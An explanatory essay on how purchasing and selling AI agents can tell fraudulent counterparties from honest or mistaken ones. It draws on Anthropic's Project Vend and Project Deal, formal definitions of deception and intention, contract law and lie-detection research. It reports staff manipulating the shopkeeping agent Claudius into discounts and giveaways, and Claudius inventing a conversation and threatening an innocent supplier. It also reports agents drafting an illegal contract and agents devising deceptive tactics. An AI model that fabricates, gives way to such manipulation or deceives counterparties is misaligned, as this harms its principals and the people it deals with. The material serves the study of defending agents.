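# How automated agents that handle money and goods can detect a counterparty's intent to exploit them

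## Agents that buy and sell, and how people have taken advantage of them

Here, an agent is a program that takes actions such as ordering goods, paying for them or agreeing a price. Most agents today run on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can read messages and write replies. Some people and firms that deal with agents try to get more out of them than an honest bargain would give. Detecting exploitative intent means working out, from what the other side says and does, whether it is trying to do this.

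One unusually well-documented case is an office shop in San Francisco. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which covers the first month or so, Claudius had written instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, email wholesalers, talk to customers on Slack and change the checkout prices. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

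Claudius was the agent in this arrangement. Its principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, was Anthropic together with Andon Labs, although its instructions described it as the machine's owner. Each customer was a counterparty, the other side of a deal. A counterparty can also be an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in December 2025, Claude agents with $100 each to spend haggled with one another over employees' belongings. They struck 186 deals, and the employees then handed over the goods. Each agent had its own principal and was a counterparty to the agents it dealt with.

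A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal beyond what the deal costs it. One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, so the shop could have made a surplus of about $85 before delivery and labour. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind when deciding on future stock. A party's outside option is what it gets if it doesn't make the deal. Claudius charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, so every customer's outside option was a free can. A customer pointed this out, but Claudius didn't change the price.

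A seller's outside option sets the lowest price it should accept. If the shop has not yet ordered an item, it loses nothing by refusing a sale, so it should reject any price below the cost of buying and delivering the item. Once the item is in stock, the purchase money is already spent, so the minimum becomes whatever another customer would pay. Claudius repeatedly agreed to prices below the minimum, sometimes because a customer pressed for them and sometimes without any pressure.

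### Phase one: discounts, gifts and metal cubes

The customers were Anthropic employees, and Anthropic concedes that they were not typical shoppers, because they tried to make Claudius misbehave. Over Slack, they persuaded it to issue many discount codes. Other customers then cited those codes to get Claudius to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

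An employee asked for a metal cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius began quoting prices for metal items without looking up what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. It isn't clear that anyone exploited Claudius here, because customers could have accepted its prices without knowing they were below cost, and Claudius was the one who failed to check. The discount codes are a clearer case of exploitation, since customers had to argue for them.

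One employee asked Claudius whether its 25% discount for Anthropic employees made sense when 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. Nearly every customer could claim the discount, so it was effectively a price cut. An item that costs the shop $3 and sells for $4 earns nothing at 25% off, and anything with a smaller mark-up loses money. Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

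The relapse rules out the simplest explanation, that nobody had pointed out the problem to Claudius. Claudius could state what was wrong with the discounts when someone raised it, but it did not apply that conclusion when the next customer asked. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial difficulties in this phase. Part of the cause may be that the shop's full history would not fit into the text the model could process at once, so Claudius depended on its own notes.

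Claudius also turned on a supplier that had done nothing wrong. On March 31, 2025, it made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Anthropic likens this sudden suspicion to other findings about over-zealous models that could put legitimate businesses at risk. Claudius also gave cubes to people who teased it, but a general instruction to be more suspicious would have made its mistake with Andon Labs worse.

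### Phase two: a profitable shop that still believed what it heard

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation, so the second phase tested whether a better-equipped shopkeeper would also be harder to exploit.

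The business improved a great deal. Anthropic judged that one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Earlier, it had tended to name a low price and an optimistic date. After the change, quotes went up and waiting times grew longer. A trade-press summary, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, describes a profit chart that shows heavy losses in April and May 2025, then steady weekly profits from October.

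It is hard to tell how much of that came from resisting exploitation. Anthropic changed many things over the same months, and the phases had no clear boundary. The cubes became easier to sell at a profit partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them in-house. Anthropic also notes that customers had begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals, so the fall in losses is weak evidence that the agent had become harder to exploit.

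A forced price check is useful as a defence because it doesn't depend on the customer's motives. Someone trying to get a cube below cost faces the same researched price as someone who just wants a cube. Staff also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below market value to resell at a profit, a trade known as arbitrage. Anthropic doesn't say whether they succeeded, but gold has a public price, so a lookup can expose this sort of request.

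No such lookup was in place when staff voted on a name for Claudius's new manager, a second agent that Anthropic had decided to add as chief executive. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". Another employee then told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. Someone then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and restore the agent they had meant for the post.

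The employee in that exchange claimed something that Claudius could not observe and that favoured the outcome the employee wanted, and Claudius treated the claim as a count of votes. It could have asked for the voters' names, or asked a few of them directly. Little was at stake and no price was involved, but a supplier who writes that "your finance department has already approved this" is making the same kind of claim, and whether the agent accepts it decides who gets paid.

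### The supervisor that shared the shopkeeper's faults

The manager was called Seymour Cash. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it. The arrangement was partly meant to stop the indiscriminate discounts, and in that respect it worked. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

Cash's other results were worse. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals and a refusal rate of about one in nine. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. If a hypothetical shop cut its 25% discounts from 100 to 20 but raised its refunds from 10 to 30, all on goods of the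 same price, the savings and the new losses would cancel exactly. The real proportions may have been better or worse, but Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic blames this for their many shared blind spots. A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 30% of bad requests, 9% get past both when their errors are independent. When they make exactly the same errors, 30% get past both, and the second reviewer only adds delay. Two copies of one model, reading much the same account of a customer, are probably closer to the second case. Cash also learned of these requests from Claudius, so when a customer's story fooled Claudius, Cash received it already endorsed.

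An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose above that and the customer paying if it fell below. Cash's research had put wholesale prices between 50 and 80 cents, so at either end of the range one side would have owed the other $60. The terms were fairly even, but the contract was illegal because the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans contracts of this kind in the United States. Neither agent mentioned the ban until another staff member did. The request would have read the same whether the engineer was setting a trap or had never heard of the Act.

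### Why it kept giving way

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It had suggested the same cause for the discounts in phase one. Nobody tested this by running the shop with an otherwise identical model that lacked such training, and the lack of price research is a simpler explanation for some of the worst early losses.

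There is still some evidence that an urge to please made Claudius pliable. Better tools fixed most of its pricing errors but left it vulnerable to people who argued with it or made things up, as one would expect if the tools addressed a lack of information and the pliability had another source. Cash was told to be strict and was lenient anyway. But even in phase one, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, which does not fit well with a blanket urge to please. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise certain requests as dangerous but treated a plea for a discount as ordinary customer service.

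Most of the people involved were playing, but Anthropic counts their play as red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. When its own staff lost interest, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who also found ways to get things free. These cases show what an agent can be talked into, but not how often an ordinary customer would try, and the models involved date from 2025. Newer models have since been tested in simulated versions of the shop that include dishonest parties.

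### Purchasing agents in ordinary commerce

Outside the laboratory, agents so far buy more than they sell, and they don't yet buy much. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who heads the consultancy Accenture Song, put their share of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 at less than 1% and said it could reach 10% the following year. On the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, agents completed 197 times as many orders in the days around Black Friday as in the previous peak season, and Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts the average order at $218. That is one vendor's count from a tiny base, and it doesn't measure agents' share of all orders. Agents can also already use payment tools such as Stripe's Link, which serves about 200 agents, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*.

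Shoppers are warier of AI agents than shops are. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. Their caution has some basis. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba attributes many of the wrong purchases to agents that misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. Better tools largely fixed this sort of incompetence at Anthropic's shop. The test did not measure how the agents would fare with a seller who lied to them.

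A buying agent faces the opposite danger from Claudius. The counterparty may want to charge it too much, or to take the money and send something worse than promised. Spending limits set by the human, which OpenAI's new Wallet applies to agents' payments, cap the loss but don't help the agent judge whom it is dealing with. A price check catches a bad price, but the agent can't check much of what a counterparty says in time, and most parties who make such claims are telling the truth. The agent therefore has to estimate from the counterparty's behaviour how likely it is that the counterparty means to exploit it, and then act on that estimate even though it may be wrong.

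## What counts as intending to exploit someone in a deal

Before an agent can estimate how likely a counterparty is to exploit it, its designer has to decide whether it should look for a bad outcome for its principal, a deceptive act by the counterparty, or an intention to gain unfairly. A successful fraud involves all three, but other deals involve only one or two, so the designer's choice determines which of those deals the agent flags.

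In an invented example, a firm's agent wants to buy 100 refurbished laptops from a supplier. Each laptop is worth $400 to the firm if the battery is new and $240 if the battery is worn. The supplier won't sell a laptop for less than $250, whatever the state of its battery. Other suppliers charge $280 to $320, typically $300, for the same model with a new battery. The agent can't check the batteries until the laptops arrive.

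### A bad outcome

Outcomes are the easiest of these things to measure, because the agent doesn't need to know the counterparty's reasons, but it does need something to compare the outcome with. Suppose the supplier bargains hard, tells no lies, and sells laptops with new batteries for $320. The firm gains $80 on each laptop compared with not having one, but loses $20 compared with the typical price. If a fair price is one that splits the two sides' $150 surplus equally, it would be $325, so the firm pays $5 less than the fair price.

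The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and notes that the victim can still gain from the deal. Its example is a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Comparing the deal with no deal misses the exploitation, because the hiker is better off buying the water. Comparing it with an equal split of the surplus even makes the seller look like the victim, since the hiker would get 99.9% of the surplus if they valued staying alive at $1 million.

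The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price that the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. John Locke had similarly argued in the seventeenth century that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. By Wertheimer's standard, the supplier who gets $320 is not exploiting the firm, because $320 is within the ordinary range. A supplier who charges $390 because it has heard that thieves emptied the firm's office last night is probably exploiting it. Applying the standard still takes judgement, since pressure doesn't always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch may pay more than usual for a sandwich without being wronged.

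Researchers who test AI agents define exploitation differently. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as an agent using private information to benefit itself and leaving others worse off. In its ten-round bargaining test, a supplier that knew the purchaser's upper price limit used it to anchor the negotiation. Read literally, this definition includes a lot of ordinary haggling, because most sellers keep their lowest price private. *Fig* (2026), a study of agents playing games, defines exploitation more narrowly as profiting from a loophole, an oversight or a gap between the stated rules and the enforced ones, and excludes ordinary competent play.

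### The stronger negotiator

A party can also lose when nobody intends to harm it. Anthropic found an example in Project Deal, its marketplace for employees' belongings, and published the results in April 2026. In the real run, the agents of all 69 participants used Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the company's most capable models, and made 186 deals. Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of those runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead.

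For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was 12% or 13% of the mean price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities, in which case these figures overstate the effect of bargaining.

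The people on the losing side mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 was the midpoint and the two ends meant the deal was unfair to one side or the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, though averages near 4 could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Anthropic also asked people to rank the runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance.

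Anthropic reports no sign that the Opus agents detected that they were facing a weaker model or aimed for anything more than a good price. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. An agent looking for bad intentions would have correctly found none, although its principal was losing money. The case would be different if a strong agent had identified a specific flaw in a weaker one and built its strategy around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this policy exploitation.

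### A deceptive act

The laptop supplier might instead say that worn batteries are new and sell the laptops at $300. The firm then loses $60 on each laptop, or $6,000 in all. Whether the supplier has deceived the agent depends on what the supplier believed.

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) sets three conditions for deception. The deceiver must intend to bring about the target's decision, the target must believe something false, and the deceiver must not believe it. The paper defines belief by behaviour, so an observer doesn't need access to a party's internal state. A party believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false.

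Their main example is a war game. A defender is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and its opponent wants to attack only if it is weak. The defender stands its ground in both cases, and the opponent never attacks. When the defender is weak, this is deception because it stands its ground to prevent an attack, the opponent acts as though the defender were strong, and the defender would behave the same way whatever its strength. A supplier that says "new batteries" regardless of what is in the laptops does much the same thing.

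A supplier that is honestly mistaken is more like the tennis umpire in another of the paper's examples. The umpire sees the ball correctly 99% of the time, but once calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire means the player to accept the call, and the player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire hasn't deceived the player because the umpire believed the call too. Similarly, a supplier may have paid a workshop to fit new batteries and never learned that it didn't, in which case the supplier hasn't deceived the firm, even though the firm still loses $60 a laptop.

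Some definitions put less weight on what the speaker had in mind. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals, and describes systems that induce false beliefs and benefit from them. Such a definition is easier to apply to machines, but it makes it harder to distinguish a mistaken supplier from a lying one.

A false statement isn't always deceptive. One Project Deal participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled over the folding bike with a story about walking dusty trails until its boots had holes in them. Presumably nobody believed this. But requiring that the target be fooled causes a problem for a purchasing agent. If the agent recognizes the supplier's lie about the batteries, the supplier hasn't deceived it under this definition, even though the agent needs to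 detect such attempts.

### An intention to gain unfairly

Attempts are easier to analyze in terms of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by the reason for a choice. Someone intends an outcome if a different action would have suited them just as well, had it been certain to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

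The same test works on the supplier that knows the batteries are worn:

- If it lies, it sells at $300 and gains $50 a laptop.
- If it tells the truth, it gains nothing, because the firm won't pay more than $240 and the supplier won't take less than $250.
- If it tells the truth but is certain to sell at $300 anyway, it gains $50, which is as good as lying.

The supplier therefore lied to make the sale. It also intended the agent to believe that the batteries were new, because the definition covers the necessary means to an end. If the agent had been certain to believe this anyway, the supplier could have said nothing.

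The firm's loss, by contrast, is a side effect, like Alice's car. If the firm were certain to lose $60 a laptop whatever the supplier said, the supplier would still lie, because the truth would still earn it nothing. So a fraudster need not intend to harm the buyer in this sense, and an agent that looked for a wish to cause harm would miss an ordinary fraud. Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, which also covers the nearly certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

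Like the fraudster, the mistaken supplier intends to make the sale and intends the agent to believe that the batteries are new, so intention alone can't distinguish them. The fraudster's intention counts as one to gain *unfairly* because the fraudster means to profit from a belief it doesn't share.

The formal version of the definition uses a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of the choices open to someone, the chance events around them and the results they value, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram represents the world as the decision-maker sees it, so a supplier can have bad intentions even if its lie fails. A supplier can also have several intentions at once. If no single outcome would have been reason enough to act, each outcome in the smallest set that would have been enough counts as intended.

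### An earlier definition, and what to compare with

This work builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intention in two steps. The first is close to the test above. Someone intends to affect a thing, such as how much a buyer pays, if some alternative action would be at least as good once that thing was fixed at the value they expect from their chosen action. The second step identifies the result they intend, which is the best one they think possible.

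Ward and colleagues show that the second step goes wrong when the best result would come only by luck. They imagine a video app that recommends addictive clips to keep people watching. The best result for the app is for a user to fall asleep with it running, which it can't bring about. Under the older definition, the app intends only that result, not the ordinary viewing that its clips cause. Similarly, if there were a small chance that the firm would pay for the laptops twice by mistake, the older definition would imply that the supplier intended the double payment and not the normal sale. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed something similar. They remark that people "hope" to win a lottery rather than intend to, and suggest that for hopes it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes.

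Both definitions compare what someone did with a reference set, a chosen list of other things they could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Likewise, the hard bargainer who gets $320 a laptop intends to earn $70 on each if the alternative is not selling, but only an extra $20 if the alternative is selling at the typical price. A designer who wants to detect fraud has to include telling the truth in the reference set. The model also has to include a variable for what the buyer believes, or it can't represent an intention to create a false belief.

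### Reading intention from behaviour

A purchasing agent can't see the supplier's diagram of the world, but Ward and colleagues offer a version of the test for outside observers, who make the outcome certain and see whether the behaviour changes. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When they told the model to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

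In the laptop deal, the agent could promise to pay $300 whatever the state of the batteries, and then ask about them again. A supplier that now admits they are worn was probably lying to get the sale. But few principals would let an agent make such a promise, and the answer could still mislead, because an honest supplier might check the batteries for the first time when asked again. The test can mislead about AI models too. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the word "C-4" led it to recognize what the text was, or to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

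People disagree about whether language models have beliefs and intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behavior. Others hold that a real belief requires some matching structure inside the system. The practical view is enough for a purchasing agent, which needs to predict whether the laptops will have new batteries and what the supplier will do if they don't.

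### Whose intention counts

Suppose the supplier also sells through an agent. The owner knows that the batteries are worn but types "new battery" into the stock records, and the sales agent reads the records and repeats the claim. The owner has deceived the buyer through the sales agent, which would have described the batteries differently if the records had been accurate. If the purchasing agent considers only the party it is talking to, it will judge this counterparty honest.

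One remedy is to look at the intent of whoever set the system up. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats an outcome as intentional if it is the reason for building the system in a certain way. An owner who gives a sales agent false records to mislead buyers fits this definition well. Similarly, English courts hold an employer liable for fraud if he keeps a salesman ignorant of the truth so that the salesman will repeat a falsehood in good faith.

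But the lie can also start with the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes owners who have committed themselves to fair dealing but whose agents work out deceptive tactics during the negotiation, such as claiming to have finished a job that they haven't. A purchasing agent that considered only the owner's intent would wrongly clear the counterparty. When deciding whether to pay, it should treat the owner and the sales agent as one counterparty and be cautious if either has bad intent. Which of them started the lie matters more afterwards, because an honest owner would want to know what the agent had been saying.

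### How the law treats state of mind

Contract law deals with the same cases, and it gives different remedies depending on what the parties knew. The usual common-law test for fraud comes from the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889). A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors thought was a formality, but it largely failed to get it. The House of Lords found no fraud because the directors had honestly believed what they said.

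Fraud therefore includes indifference to the truth but not carelessness. The behavioural definition of belief gives much the same result. A supplier that forgot to check its listing still believes the listing if it would have corrected it on learning about the batteries, but not if it would have left it up anyway.

If a seller makes a false statement but believes it with good reason, lawyers call it an innocent misrepresentation. The buyer can usually undo the contract and recover the money, but generally can't claim damages as a fraud victim could. A seller who carelessly makes a false statement may owe damages, as a fraudulent seller would. The details vary between countries. Courts can't observe a state of mind, so judges have to infer it from outward signs.

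Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable bargain, a very one-sided deal between unequal parties, even when nobody has lied. A leading example is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto under a standard Uber contract, which sent disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting the process cost US$14,500, close to his annual income. Uber argued that a bargain should count as unconscionable only if, among other things, the stronger party had knowingly taken advantage of the weaker one. Seven of the nine judges disagreed and required only unequal bargaining power and an unduly one-sided deal, reasoning that accidental exploitation hurts the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation. Some other courts do look for wrongdoing by the stronger party.

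### Which target suits which use

The law uses all three targets for different purposes, and an agent can do the same. They give these answers for the five counterparties:

| Counterparty | Bad outcome for the other side? | Deceptive act? | Intention to gain unfairly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainer who tells no lies | Only against the typical price | No | No |
| Supplier who believes a false claim | Yes | No | No |
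| Fraudster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger negotiator | Yes, by a few dollars | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Agent that repeats its owner's lie | Yes | By the owner | By the owner |

Outcomes are a good basis for price limits, audits and tests of the agent itself. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), for instance, judges opponents by how much worse off they leave their target, even when their messages look harmless. Only an audit of many deals can reveal a gap like the one in Project Deal. But a bad outcome is a poor reason to accuse anyone, since honest mistakes and better bargaining produce bad outcomes too.

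Deception matters when the agent decides how far to rely on what a counterparty says. The most important thing about a single claim is whether it is true. Worn batteries cost the firm $60 a laptop whether or not the supplier knew about them, so a battery report is worth asking for either way. But evidence that the supplier didn't believe its claim casts doubt on everything else it has said, including things the agent can't check.

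An agent should judge a counterparty's intent when a decision depends on what the counterparty will do next, such as whether to pay in advance, order again or report it. A mistaken supplier will probably replace the batteries when it learns of the error, while a fraudster will probably stall. For these decisions, a counterparty is exploitative if its principal or its agent chooses what to say or demand in order to profit from a belief of the other side's that it doesn't share, or from a weakness that it has no fair claim to use. The agent judging the counterparty has to consider at least two other explanations, that the counterparty is honest or that it is mistaken, because a mistaken supplier can send the same message as a fraudulent one.

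## How people come to suspect a counterparty

People also have to tell fraudulent suppliers from honest and mistaken ones, and some of their methods work much better than others. For example, they are bad at judging from someone's manner whether that person is lying, but good at noticing who has taken a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Over four centuries, judges have developed their own method for inferring fraud.

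### Trusting until something triggers doubt

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that most of the time people believe what others tell them without considering whether it is honest. When Clare and Levine (2019) asked people, without mentioning lies, what they had thought about while listening to someone, few brought up honesty. In *When to believe lies*, a general-audience article for IAI, Levine argues that checking every statement would be an impossible burden. In his theory, people become suspicious when something triggers it, which might be an obvious motive to lie, a nervous manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. A strong enough trigger makes them look for evidence, and if they find none they may go back to believing.

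People are poor at detecting lies even when researchers ask them to look for them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Because they also mistook 39% of the truths for lies, an accusation from one of these judges is weak evidence of a lie.

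In such experiments, usually half the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines this in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. Lies are presumably rarer in ordinary business. If one statement in ten were a lie and the judges performed as before, they would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. But that person would miss every lie, and one lie about the laptop batteries costs the firm $6,000.

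People may be bad at catching lies because they look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Another possible reason is that liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. Hartwig (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, compares the two explanations and finds more support for the second. DePaulo and colleagues had earlier reviewed 158 possible cues and found that most had no link with lying and the rest were mostly weak. Experience doesn't seem to help. In Aamodt and Custer's 2006 review of 108 studies, police officers, detectives and judges did no better than students.

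These experiments leave out most of what people do to detect lies in real life, such as asking around or looking something up. When Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a recent lie, most said they had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. Hardly any had relied on the liar's manner alone.

An agent could copy people's default of believing others and their triggers for suspicion, without judging manner. It would accept the laptop supplier's routine statements, but start checking them if the serial numbers showed that the laptops were older than listed. Tone is the closest thing to manner in written messages, and the human results give little reason to think that hesitant wording means a lie or that friendly wording means honesty.

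### Checking claims and their sources

People must already be paying some attention to notice anything that triggers doubt. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) raises this objection to theories that people trust by default and doubt only when something prompts them to. It compares a listener to someone walking through a crowd, who trusts other people not to bump into them but still keeps an eye on where everyone is going, and watches more closely if someone is behaving erratically. The paper suggests that a listener may work out what a message would mean for them if it were true and, at the same time, assess whether to believe it.

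In the second process, the listener checks both the source and the content. The source has to be competent, meaning in a position to know, and honest, which depends partly on whether its interests match the listener's. The content should fit what the listener already knows. Sperber and colleagues call this vigilance and distinguish it from distrust, since someone can check a claim and then believe it.

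The psychologist Daniel Gilbert reported evidence that people accept claims automatically. Participants in his team's experiment thought they were learning Hopi words. They read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false sentences as true, as we would expect if people first believe a sentence and only afterwards reject it.

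But the participants in that experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with sentences that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people don't bother to check a claim when nothing depends on whether it is true.

The poor results in lie detection are some evidence against this theory, since effectively vigilant listeners should catch more than 47% of lies. Communication may stay useful mainly because most speakers are honest. However, the judges in those experiments mostly had a stranger's statement and nothing to compare it with.

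A purchasing agent can follow the same principle and check the claims that would change its decision if they were false. It is worth checking whether a laptop's battery is new, since that changes the laptop's value by $160, but probably not whether the supplier's warehouse is busy this week. The agent should also ask how the supplier knows. A reseller that never opens the laptops may be honest but unable to say whether the batteries are new, whereas the workshop that fitted them should know. If the supplier says the firm's finance department has approved a payment, the agent can ask the department, using contact details that didn't come from the supplier.

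### Looking for rule-breakers

Some checks concern what people have done. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle using four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check whether any card breaks the rule, you must turn over the A and the 7. Typically fewer than a quarter of people get this right. Many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

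The psychologist Leda Cosmides gave people the same problem in the form of a social exchange. In her 1989 study, students read about an imaginary culture in which a man could eat cassava root, a prized food, only if he had a tattoo on his face. Each card stood for one man, with what he was eating on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other. About 75% of the students correctly chose the man eating cassava root and the man with no tattoo. When the story presented a similar rule as a description of local habits, only 21% chose correctly.

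Cosmides also reversed the rule so that the men who might be cheating were no longer the logically correct answer. Most students still picked the possible cheats, which suggests that they weren't simply reasoning more logically. Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that people evolved a mental mechanism specialised for detecting cheats in exchanges.

Other psychologists accept the results but not the explanation. Cheng and Holyoak had already proposed that people reason well about permissions in general. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where nobody is exchanging anything. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) got participants to score high on rules unrelated to exchange by making it obvious what a violation would look like and why it mattered. On their account, people choose the right cards because the wording draws attention to the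 relevant case.

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby replied in 2010 with experiments that kept the rule the same but varied the possible rule-breakers. People were less likely to look for violations if these would be accidental, if the violator had nothing to gain, or if cheating was difficult. This is hard to explain as a general skill at reasoning about permissions, though a critic could answer that innocent violations are less relevant to the people being tested. The experiments don't settle the argument over evolution, but the three conditions are useful to an agent either way.

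Software can easily apply the logic of the cards. Suppose the laptop supplier may keep a deposit only if it ships within five days. The agent should check the deposits the supplier kept and the orders it didn't ship on time. Checking only the orders that shipped on time can't reveal a violation, just as turning over the 4 can't. A violation may be an honest mistake, so the agent should then ask, as people seem to, whether the supplier gained from the breach, whether it could have known, and whether it could easily have cheated on purpose.

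### Reading intent from the alternatives someone passed up

Economists have studied intent with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the division, neither gets anything. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave the proposer only two options. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8/2), and the other varied from game to game. A responder who cared only about the final amounts would treat an 8/2 offer the same way in every game.

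Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the experiment with 50 students in Australia. Their participants believed they were playing against other people, though a computer made the offers. The researchers also told a separate group of 45 students that a coin flip would decide the proposer's offer. In each version, these percentages of responders rejected 8/2:

| Proposer's other option | Falk and colleagues | Güney and Newell | Güney and Newell, with a coin flip |
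|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 27% | 42% | 33% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% | 14% | 22% |
| 10/0 | 9% | 18% | 15% |

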